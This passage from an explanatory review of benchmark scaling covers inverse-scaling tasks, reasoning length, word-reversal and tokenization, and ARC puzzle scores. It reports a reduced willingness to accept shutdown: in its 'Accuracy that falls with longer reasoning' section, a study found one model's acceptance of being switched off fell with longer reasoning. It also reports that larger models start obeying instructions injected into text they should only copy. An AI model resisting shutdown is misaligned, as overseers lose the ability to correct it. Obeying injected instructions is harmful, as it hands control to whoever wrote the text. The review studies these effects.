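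However, chain-of-thought prompting more than halved the largest model's score on Sig Figs and lowered its score on Repetitive Algebra. Wei and colleagues also write that it made scores on Pattern Match Suppression rise steadily with model size, but the scores in their full results are 1.8%, 87.1%, 42.0% and 52.2%, from the smallest model to the largest.

The scoring changed along with the prompt. For chain-of-thought answers, Wei and colleagues let the model write freely and checked for an exact match, so a model that wrote nothing usable scored zero instead of about 50%. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.5% on Memo Trap and 0.8% on Resisting Correction. Some curves therefore rise partly because the smallest model couldn't follow the format. Wei and colleagues note that this explains the rising curve on Redefine.

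The contest organisers had also added examples to the prompts for Anthropic's models, Gopher and Chinchilla, using up to 72 where they fitted. The examples improved most of the trends. On Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, they raised accuracy for Anthropic's models of every size, but accuracy still fell with scale among the largest. On Sig Figs, examples made all the models worse, whereas a single example had helped PaLM.

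Extra training in following instructions also had mixed effects. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell more steeply in the instruction-trained versions of GPT-3 and Anthropic's models, even though the task consists of following an instruction. On the injected-instruction task, the instruction-trained families included the models with the highest loss. In every family, performance on this task followed an inverted U, improving up to about $10^{21}$ FLOPs and then getting worse. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because small models can't copy the text reliably, while more capable ones start to obey the command inside it. They expect this weakness to last longer than the others because instruction training doesn't separate instructions from other text, though they say marking the parts of the prompt during training could reduce it.

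### GPT-4 and later models

McKenzie and colleagues received results on five of the tasks for GPT-4 and an early version of it with extra training on human preferences. Both did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap, and GPT-4 without the extra training did worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI separately reported that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

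These results show that scores can fall across a series of models before a later model scores perfectly, and that a much more capable model can still be misled by a memorised phrase. They don't cleanly extend the GPT-3 curves, because nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's size or training compute, and McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure it belonged to the same family.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave nine of the prize tasks (all except Sig Figs and the injected instruction) to three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how much reasoning the models wrote before answering.

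- On Modus Tollens, all three stayed above 98% at every reasoning length, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect.
- On Resisting Correction, all three improved as they reasoned for longer.
- On NeQA and Into the Unknown, accuracy was flat.
- On Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning. On Redefine, the OpenAI models stayed about the same.
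- On Memo Trap, the OpenAI models improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

The datasets had been public for over two years by then, so the models may have seen them in training. Gema and colleagues also varied reasoning length rather than model size, so a flat line on NeQA doesn't show whether larger models in the same family now do better or worse.

The weakness behind Redefine also appears outside the contest. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three language models on questions that depended on a special definition, some drawn from commercial contracts. Familiar words with a new meaning caused the most errors. On the contract questions, supplying the contract's own definition fixed only about half of the errors. The study doesn't show how performance changes with model size, and contracts are hard for other reasons,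 but the results suggest that models still fall back on usual meanings in text more realistic than "π = 462".

Few of the prize's inverse trends persist in these results. Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra have the clearest reversals, with high scores from PaLM 540B and near-perfect ones from most later models. Modus Tollens scores are high too, but they are weak evidence because the correct answer is always "Yes". In PaLM, Into the Unknown and Redefine stayed inverse only with the original prompts. Pattern Match Suppression also stayed inverse with the fixed example, but not with random examples or written working. Memo Trap seems most likely to be a lasting problem, since GPT-4 failed it and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse with reasoning, though a worked example raised PaLM's score to 82.5%. For the injected instruction, the latest comparison within a model family is from PaLM, where the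 largest model improved slightly.

### Accuracy that falls with longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues ran the prize tasks as a comparison for their own tasks, which they designed so that accuracy would fall as a model reasoned for longer. In one setup, they controlled the amount of reasoning by putting a target length or effort level in the prompt. In another, they let the model choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest answers.

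One set of questions describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the questions contained irrelevant Python code instead of probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%, while o3's improved. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% on questions with five distracting statements, but only when it chose its own reasoning length.

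In their written reasoning, the models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractions. Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox. Adding distracting statements to these questions often improved accuracy, especially for o3. Their explanation is that models try to apply the known solution when they recognise a puzzle, and the extra text makes the puzzle harder to recognise.

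They found a similar drift when the model used real data to estimate students' grades from details of their lifestyles. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades, far higher than the other features. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its estimates depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt largely fixed this.

The results are more convincing when the prompt sets the reasoning length. When the model chooses the length, a long answer may be a result of its difficulty instead of the cause, because a model that has lost track of a problem tends to keep writing. On the logic-grid puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did better when the prompt requested more reasoning, but when they chose the length, their longest answers were less accurate than their shortest ones. Forcing them to stop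 early would have lowered their accuracy, although the second comparison alone suggests the opposite.

Gema and colleagues also tested 15 sets of questions about AI safety, and most showed flat or noisy trends. The exception they stress is a set about shutdown. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4 often wrote that it wasn't sure whether its stated preference was real.

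There was no such decline on ordinary arithmetic problems or on counting questions with distractions from unrelated fields such as philosophy. Gema and colleagues conclude that the errors that grow with reasoning length differ from those that grew with training compute in the prize tasks. Their counting questions are artificial, and since the answer is always 2, a model that reasons little could score well partly by defaulting to 2.

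Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, claims more broadly that long answers hurt large models on ordinary benchmarks. From 1,485 problems, he selected 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat much larger ones. Asking for short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and cut their gap with the smaller models from 44 points to 15. But he chose the problems because large models did badly on them with the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt would tend to help them. The "large" group also included models with 32 and 67 billion parameters, below his own cutoff for large models.

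Whether accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer can depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised the peak slightly, to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 reasoning tokens.

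## Rearranging letters within words

Unlike the prize tasks, rearranging the letters of a word involves nothing that could mislead a model, and a few lines of code can do it. Yet the largest GPT-3 model almost never restored a reversed word to its correct spelling.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* includes five letter tasks. In each one, the model reads a distorted word and has to write the original:

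- Cycled letters: "lyinevitab" for "inevitably".
- Harder anagrams, which keep only the first and last letters in place: "criroptuon" for "corruption".
- Easier anagrams, which keep the first two and last two letters in place: "opoepnnt" for "opponent".
- Random insertion, which puts a space or punctuation mark between letters: "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession".
- Reversal: "stcejbo" for "objects".

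OpenAI built each test from the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 100 solved examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Cycled letters | Harder anagrams | Easier anagrams | Random insertion | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.63 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 9.27 | 1.27 | 4.80 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
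| 760 million | 10.7 | 2.13 | 7.59 | 2.19 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.5 | 3.05 | 9.87 | 4.18 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.7 | 3.81 | 12.6 | 6.61 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 21.9 | 5.49 | 18.9 | 11.0 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 27.7 | 8.38 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 37.9 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 67.2 | 0.44 |

Scores on the first four tasks rose with each increase in model size. On reversal, the largest model got about 44 out of 10,000 words right, and OpenAI's researchers concluded that none of the models could do it. A few of those words may be palindromes such as "level", which a model gets right by copying. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the count went from 42 to 44, which is no measurable gain, while scores on the other tasks grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.5.

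A test of 10,000 words is large enough to detect small improvements, so sample size can't explain the flat line on reversal. Compounding errors can't explain it either, because the answer is an ordinary word that GPT-3 usually writes in one or two tokens. The model also didn't need more solved examples to recognise the task. On random insertion, the largest model scored 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100, but on reversal it scored 0.48% with one and 0.44% with 100.

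Small models from 2025 did no better. *MesaNet* (2025) reports results on the same five tasks for models with 145 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored above 1% only on cycled letters and the easier anagrams, the two tasks on which the smallest GPT-3 models had also done best.

### Two similar tasks with different labels

BIG-bench has its own versions of some of these tasks. Wei and colleagues listed word unscrambling as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and cycled letters as flat, meaning no model scored above chance. The flat result is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's 37.9% on cycled letters in OpenAI's test.

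The range of models can't be the reason, because Wei and colleagues used the same model families to sort both tasks. Difficulty is also a poor explanation. Cycling a word leaves long runs of letters intact, and GPT-3 did two and a half times better on cycled letters than on the harder anagrams. The unscrambling task looks at least as hard as those anagrams. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives an example, apparently from the BIG-bench version, in which the model must unscramble "ormf". Both "form" and "from" fit, so a scorer with a single target word would mark one of them wrong.

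The prompts differed more. Wei and colleagues' plot for unscrambling uses two solved examples, while OpenAI used 100. But even with one example, the largest GPT-3 scored 21.7% on OpenAI's cycled letters, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. The other possible causes are the wording of the question, the choice of words and the scoring. Wei and colleagues list the flat tasks only by name, so the cause remains unclear, but GPT-3's scores show that cycling letters was not beyond the models of 2020.

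Unscrambling also looks emergent partly because of how results are presented. On OpenAI's harder anagrams with one example, accuracy rose from 0.2% at 125 million parameters to 1.3% at 1.3 billion, 3.7% at 13 billion and 8.6% at 175 billion. On a 0–100% plot, this steady climb would look like a flat line with a rise at the end.

### What a model reads instead of letters

The usual explanation for poor performance on letter tasks is tokenization. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, passes the model a number for each one, so the model never sees the letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To write the word backwards in one go, a model has to

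1. recall the letters in each of the three tokens,
2. reverse the letters in each token, giving "rts", "wa" and "yrreb",
3. reverse the order of the three pieces, and
4. write "yrrebwarts" with tokens that may have nothing in common with the ones it read.

OpenAI's test instead gave the model the reversed word and asked for the original, but this required the same operations. If "stcejbo" reaches the model as "st", "ce", "j" and "bo", the model must turn these into "ob", "j", "ec" and "ts" before it can recognise "objects".

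This account fits the pattern of GPT-3's scores. Cycling leaves most of a word's tokens usable, and the easier anagrams keep the letters at both ends in place. Random insertion keeps the letters in order and mostly gives each its own token. The largest model did best on that task, so it could assemble a word from visible letters. Reversal hides the letters inside tokens and puts them in the wrong order. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that anagrams require a search, since several words may fit the same letters. A reversed word has only one answer, so reversal should be easier than anagrams if tokens weren't a problem.

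A model can learn spelling only indirectly, because writers seldom mention the letters in a word. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a lack of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A word $W$ fully determines its spelling $C$, so $I(W;C) = H(C)$, where $H(C)$ is the total uncertainty about the spelling. But the surrounding text $X$ contains almost no information about the letters, so $I(X;C) \approx 0$ in the training data. The model also has to learn the same spelling many times. For example, according to Rabe and colleagues, GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 versions of "apple", which differ in details such as capitalization and leading spaces.

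Models do learn some spelling despite this. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that they can spell out single tokens even though the letters aren't readily available in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. The model reconstructs the spelling in its middle and higher layers. A model that has to reverse a word in a single pass may therefore have few layers left to rearrange the letters, though the study didn't test reversal.

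### Giving the model the letters

Researchers have to vary the input format and the model's size separately to tell which one is the obstacle. Cosma and colleagues did this with small models trained on 19 artificial tasks, 12 of which involved letters, including several kinds of reversal. They invented vocabularies of random "words" of equal length, so that a model could succeed only by learning which letters each token contained. Some models received only tokens, while others had an extra module of about a million parameters that gave each token access to its letters.

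The table gives the number of training steps before accuracy on the letter tasks passed 0.5%, for four-letter words. Training stopped at 750,000 steps.

| Parameters | 8,192 words, tokens only | 8,192 words, with letters | 16,384 words, tokens only | 16,384 words, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | over 750,000 | 77,000 | over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
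| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Size clearly helps, since the two larger models learned the tasks from tokens alone and the smallest didn't. But giving the smallest model the letters worked about as well as making it 15 times larger.

A larger vocabulary also slows learning. Cosma and colleagues use a model from percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one network, and treat tokens and letters as the points to be linked. This theoretical model predicts that learning time is proportional to $\sqrt{|V| \cdot K}$, where $|V|$ is the number of words and $K$ the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should multiply the time by 1.41. In the table, the token-only models took 1.44 times as long at 45 million parameters and 1.36 times as long at 150 million. When Cosma and colleagues switched to Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2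 and Llama 2, the token-only model failed to learn the letter tasks at all.

The letter skills reportedly emerge suddenly, but the scoring probably exaggerates how suddenly. Each input is a 16-word sentence, and its full reversal is 79 characters long, including spaces. Under exact match, a model with independent errors would need about 94% accuracy per character to reach the 0.5% threshold. The comparison between models still holds, because they were all scored the same way.

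Unlike GPT-3, these models also practised the letter tasks directly. Rabe and colleagues trained ordinary language models on general text and added information about each token's spelling to its embedding. In the largest model, labelled 816 million parameters, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter in a word, and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. On reversal, the model got all 100 words wrong with or without the spelling information, usually by writing the word forwards. They conclude that reversal needs more than access to the letters. However, 100 words may have been too few to detect a slight improvement, since GPT-3 models of similar size scored below 0.2%.

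Models that read single characters or bytes remove tokens from the test, but they learn more slowly and need more data, according to Cosma and colleagues. They also use far more compute for the same text. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) note in *SubTokenTest* that even models without a fixed tokenizer struggle with letter-level tasks. The missing experiment would train a family of byte-level models and a family of token-level models on the same text, in several sizes, and test both on reversing words.

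### Spelling the word out first

A model can also expose the letters itself by writing them down, since each letter then becomes a token it can read. Hou and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing reasoning models with models that answer at once. Their benchmark doesn't include reversal, but it has tasks that need similar skills. The model breaks a text into a log of keystrokes in one task, works out the final text from a log in another, and works with Morse and Caesar ciphers in a third. The last column of the table gives the average number of tokens per answer on the keystroke tasks.

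| Model | Text to keystrokes | Keystrokes to text | Ciphers | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 25% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 100% | 40% | 1,011 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 0% | 30% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 94% | 43% | 2,102 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 13% | 0% | 0% | 1,623 |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen, 32 billion (reasoning) | 42% | 0% | 0% | 2,311 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could spell words out but never rebuilt a text from keystrokes. GPT-5 and R1 almost always could. Hou and colleagues found that these reasoning models did it by writing words out letter by letter, using up to 100 times as many tokens. The cipher scores are low mostly because long outputs were scored by exact match. GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the targets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

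Written reasoning wasn't enough for the smaller models, which suggests that size still matters even when a model can write the letters down. The amount of reasoning also matters. When Hou and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, its cipher score fell from 38% to 14%.

Extra training can make up for some of the difference in model size. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that further training on text-manipulation tasks raised the accuracy of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 39 to 57 points on average. Their accuracy on random strings rose from 14–22% to 67–74%, while their scores on general tests such as MMLU barely changed. The models answered by writing programs, so they had learned to write correct code rather than to rearrange the letters themselves.

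The evidence suggests that GPT-3 failed at reversing words because it was too small, and that its input format raised the size needed to succeed. Cosma and colleagues' larger models eventually learned letter tasks from tokens alone, so tokens don't make such tasks impossible. But a 13-fold increase in size did not measurably improve GPT-3's reversal, and nobody has published a curve showing how large a model trained the same way would have to be to start succeeding. The size needed to answer directly matters less for models that can write out their working. GPT-5's keystroke results make it likely that it can reverse an ordinary word this way, but only a test would confirm it.

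## ARC grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has its own rule, so no short program solves them all, whereas a short program can reverse any word. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the collection in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

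Here is a small made-up example, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the black background:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
input     output      input     output      input     output
0 3 0 0   0 0 0 0     2 0 0 0   0 0 0 0     0 4 0 7   ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 6   0 0 0 0     0 0 5 0   2 0 0 0     0 0 0 0   ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 0   0 3 0 6     2 0 0 0   2 0 5 0     1 4 0 0   ? ? ? ?
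```

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of their column and stack up, so the rows of the correct answer, from top to bottom, are 0 0 0 0, 0 4 0 0 and 1 4 0 7. The first example also fits a simpler rule, in which each column's colour appears once in the bottom row. The second example rules that out, because both 2s remain in its output.

Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver must also choose the size of the output. A single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect. A random guess at the small grid above would be right once in $10^{12}$ tries, even if the size were known. A full-size grid has $10^{900}$ possible fillings, so chance accuracy is practically zero.

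### Direct answers from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

Wei and colleagues put ARC on their 2022 list of flat BIG-bench tasks, but they give no scores for it.

In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) tested four sizes of Meta's LLaMA and several OpenAI models on 800 public ARC puzzles. The results are detailed enough to show a trend. The models had to write the output grid straight away. The table gives the number of puzzles each model solved on the first attempt, the number it solved within three attempts, and the number for which it wrote a grid of the right size.

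| Model | First attempt | Three attempts | Right grid size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 2 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 3 | 10 | 85 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 7 | 14 | 201 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 8 | 18 | 334 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 14 | 33 | 429 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 23 | 50 | 408 |
| GPT-4 (size unpublished) | 74 | 117 | 567 |

The LLaMA curve rises slowly. Guessing solves nothing, so even 23 puzzles out of 800 is well above chance, but the curve would look flat on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. If the odds of solving a puzzle kept growing at the rate seen between 13 and 65 billion parameters, a LLaMA model would need to be nearly 200 times larger than the largest one to solve half of the puzzles on its first attempt. Four points are a weak basis for that figure, but it gives a rough idea of how shallow the slope is.

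For later models, the best record comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It runs contests and tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to the companies' servers. The original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, and its semi-private set has 100 puzzles. The scores below come from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), their later paper on the second benchmark, and ARC Prize's web pages.

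| Model | Trained to reason at length | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | No | 4.5% | not listed |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 5% | not listed |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No | 10.3% | $0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | 14% | not listed |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 15.8% | $0.08 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Yes | 18% | not listed |
| o3-mini, high effort (OpenAI) | Yes | 34.5% | $0.41 |
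| o3 as released, medium effort | Yes | 53% | not listed |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | Yes | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | Yes | 87.5% | $4,560 |

GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles in 2020. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in early 2025, reached only 10.3%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of general-purpose models between 2020 and early 2024 at more than 10,000-fold. That figure can hardly start from GPT-3, since 10,000 times its training compute would be over 1,000 times PaLM's. Even so, the range of scale is much wider than the one Wei and colleagues had.

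These models don't form a proper scaling curve, because they come from different companies with different training data, and OpenAI hasn't published the size or compute of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also had two attempts at each puzzle, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview had one. On 100 puzzles, the difference between GPT-4o's 5% and GPT-4.5's 10.3% is about one and a half standard errors.

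### The o3 results

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles when it made 6 attempts at each one internally and 87.5% when it made 1,024.

Estimates of what these runs cost differ. ARC Prize has repriced them twice and now estimates $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, based on OpenAI's o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper gives $200 and $20,000. The token counts are more certain. The smaller run used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle and the larger one 57 million, which is about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The extra 12 points therefore came from drawing about 170 times as many samples of similar length.

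Generating this much text takes little compute compared with training. If o3 were the size of GPT-3, writing 57 million tokens for one puzzle would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming two operations per parameter per token. All 100 puzzles together would take less than 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Two details make the preview's scores hard to interpret. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untuned version to compare it with. OpenAI later released a different model under the same name, which scored 53% at medium effort. Both models scored far above GPT-4.5.

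Training a model to reason didn't guarantee a large gain, though. DeepSeek R1's 15.8% is only slightly more than one standard error above GPT-4.5's 10.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to R1's score without long reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the verified scores of 2026

ARC Prize released a second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It keeps the same format, but the puzzles have larger grids, more objects and several rules that interact, or a rule whose effect depends on the context. ARC Prize also removed the puzzles that contestants in 2020 had solved by brute-force program search. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average time a person needs at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Every puzzle in the new evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, and ARC Prize (2025) reports an average human score of 60%.

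Every system's score fell back to near zero on the new puzzles. GPT-4.5 scored 0.0%, and the released o3 scored 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues reasonably treat scores under 5% as noise, since ARC Prize first listed o3-mini at 0.0% and two months later at 3.0%.

Scores then rose quickly. The entries in the next table come from different kinds of test, so the second column matters as much as the third.

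| System | Kind of entry | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Single model, direct answer | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| o3, medium effort | Single reasoning model | 3.0% | not listed |
| NVARC | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single reasoning model | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | Single reasoning model | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| Land's system | Several models combined | 72.9% | $38.99 |

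The NVARC figure, from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), is for a fully private set of puzzles, and contestants had to run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists the GPT-5.2 and Land figures, which are ARC Prize's verified results as of 3 February 2026. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports the Qwen result, which ARC Prize itself measured on an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

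ARC Prize tests a single model on either benchmark by sending it the puzzle and receiving a grid, with no code execution, web search or surrounding agent program. The two harnesses it reports separately for newer models are for ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark, and don't affect these scores. A combined system's score depends partly on the software that chooses among the models' answers, so the 72.9% from Land's system isn't a point on any model's scaling curve.

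The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so it has little left to measure. ARC Prize's July 2026 results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97.5%, and ARC Prize has also verified 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. OpenAI's own launch table lists 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Other developers report results only on public puzzles. For example, Poetiq claims over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with an open model, for less than a cent per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* points out that many models do much worse on the semi-private puzzles than on the public ones.

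The same article describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's logic. The verified scores are still accurate, since the semi-private puzzles remain unseen or nearly so. But a high score in 2026 may reflect both better general reasoning and training on thousands of similar puzzles, which GPT-3 and PaLM never had.

### How much the scoring hid

Exact match is harsh on large grids for the same reason as on long sums. With independent errors and 99% accuracy per cell, a model would get a 3-by-3 grid right 91% of the time, a 10-by-10 grid 37% of the time and a 30-by-30 grid about 0.01% of the time.

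These figures exaggerate the problem, because cell errors aren't independent. A model that has found the rule usually gets nearly every cell right, while one that hasn't gets a whole region wrong. But near misses do occur. On one puzzle that the largest LLaMA solved, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that the next largest had skipped a row and missed one yellow cell. Under exact match it scored zero, the same as the smaller models, which had barely produced a coherent grid.

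The share of correct cells is an obvious continuous alternative to exact match. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of how Google's Gemma-4-26B solves ARC puzzles internally, uses this score and gives zero to any grid of the wrong shape. The unmodified model solved about 23% of the puzzles exactly. When the researchers interfered with parts of the network, exact match fell to almost nothing in every condition, so they couldn't tell which parts mattered more.

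The share of correct cells has a serious flaw as a scaling metric, though, because many rules leave most of the grid unchanged. In the made-up puzzle above, copying the test input unchanged gets 8 of the 12 cells right, and the wrong rule, with one cell per colour in the bottom row, gets 11. A family of models could therefore climb from 0 to 92% on this puzzle by learning to write a grid of the right shape and then applying the wrong rule. The count of right-sized grids rose from 201 to 408 between the smallest and largest LLaMA, but it has a similar weakness because the examples often show the correct size.

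The probability a model assigns to the correct grid would be more informative than exact match, especially when compared with the probability it assigns to the grid produced by a plausible but wrong rule. If the gap between the two grew with LLaMA model size while exact match stayed near zero, the small models were learning rules. Published curves of this kind are hard to find, so how much scoring contributed to the 2022 result remains unmeasured.

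The scoring rule can't explain the later jump, because GPT-4.5 and o3 were both graded by exact match and only o3 solved more than half of the puzzles.

### Grids as lines of text

A language model reads a grid as one long string, row by row. Two cells side by side are neighbours in the string, but in a grid ten cells wide, a cell and the one below it are about eleven tokens apart. In the made-up puzzle, the model has to follow columns whose cells are separated in this way.

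Bober-Irizar and Banerjee encoded each grid cell as exactly one token, which avoids the trouble models have with letters hidden inside words. They also gave the model a rotated and a transposed copy of each puzzle, so that columns became rows. Most models then solved about twice as many puzzles or more. Some of that gain must come from having three guesses instead of one, and they didn't run three guesses on the original puzzle to separate the two effects. They also skipped any puzzle longer than 2,048 tokens, which removed many of the largest grids.

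*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) varies how grids are written as text, comparing digits with colour words and several separators between cells on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also stresses the value of representing a grid by the objects in it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) checks how many correct answers were marked wrong because the model wrote its grid in a format other than the one requested. Accepting other formats changed most scores only slightly, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 60.2% to 72.5% in one setting.

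The same weights can also score differently under different conditions. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize's run of Qwen3.8-27B solved 40, while *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports solving 52 with the same base model and its own setup. None of these effects could turn 10% into 75%, but they are as large as the gaps between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Pretraining scale or long reasoning

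Two explanations fit this record. One is that scaling up pretraining, the initial training on general text, failed on ARC and a new training method succeeded. ARC Prize took this view in 2024, arguing that no amount of extra compute for GPT-4 would have produced o3's results. The other is that pretraining had already built most of the ability, but models could use it only when they had room to write out steps, each building on the last.

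The best evidence for the second explanation comes from GPT-4o, which scored 5% when it answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had it write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs and kept the ones that worked. This method scored 43% on the semi-private set without further training the model. So GPT-4o could often express the right rule even though it almost never produced the right grid directly.

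But the search contributed to the result by discarding programs that failed on the examples, a check that a model answering directly doesn't have. In the 2020 contest, brute-force search with no language model scored 20%, and Chollet and colleagues calculate that all the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles.

Other results suggest that very large pretraining runs weren't necessary:

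- An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the public evaluation puzzles after Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained it briefly on each puzzle's own examples before it answered.
- Networks with 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text at all reached competitive scores in the 2025 contest year, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.
- Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-4.5, almost certainly a much larger model, scored 0.0%.

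The systems in these examples do substantial work on each puzzle before answering. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues claimed that no system that predicted the grid directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%. Their table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% with a direct prompt, so the 11% ceiling is doubtful, but the gap between systems that work on each puzzle first and those that predict directly is real.

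The Qwen results also show how much computation affects scores when the model stays nearly the same. Under the contest's limit of 12 hours for the whole test, six runs without the team's own extra training averaged 22.7% on the semi-private puzzles. One of the six used another group's fine-tuned version. ARC Prize's run, which had no such limit, scored 42.4%. With extra training on ARC-style puzzles, the team's best run reached 44.0% within the 12 hours, so the training raised the score about as much as the additional time did.

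The 2022 label "flat" was a fair description of direct answers, which were nearly always wrong, but it was mistaken as a judgment of language models. Even for direct answers it is too strong, because the LLaMA models improved under exact match. The evidence isn't enough to determine how much of o3's gain came from pretraining and how much from the reasoning training. GPT-4o's programs suggest that pretraining contributed a lot, and R1's modest score suggests that being trained to write long reasoning wasn't enough.

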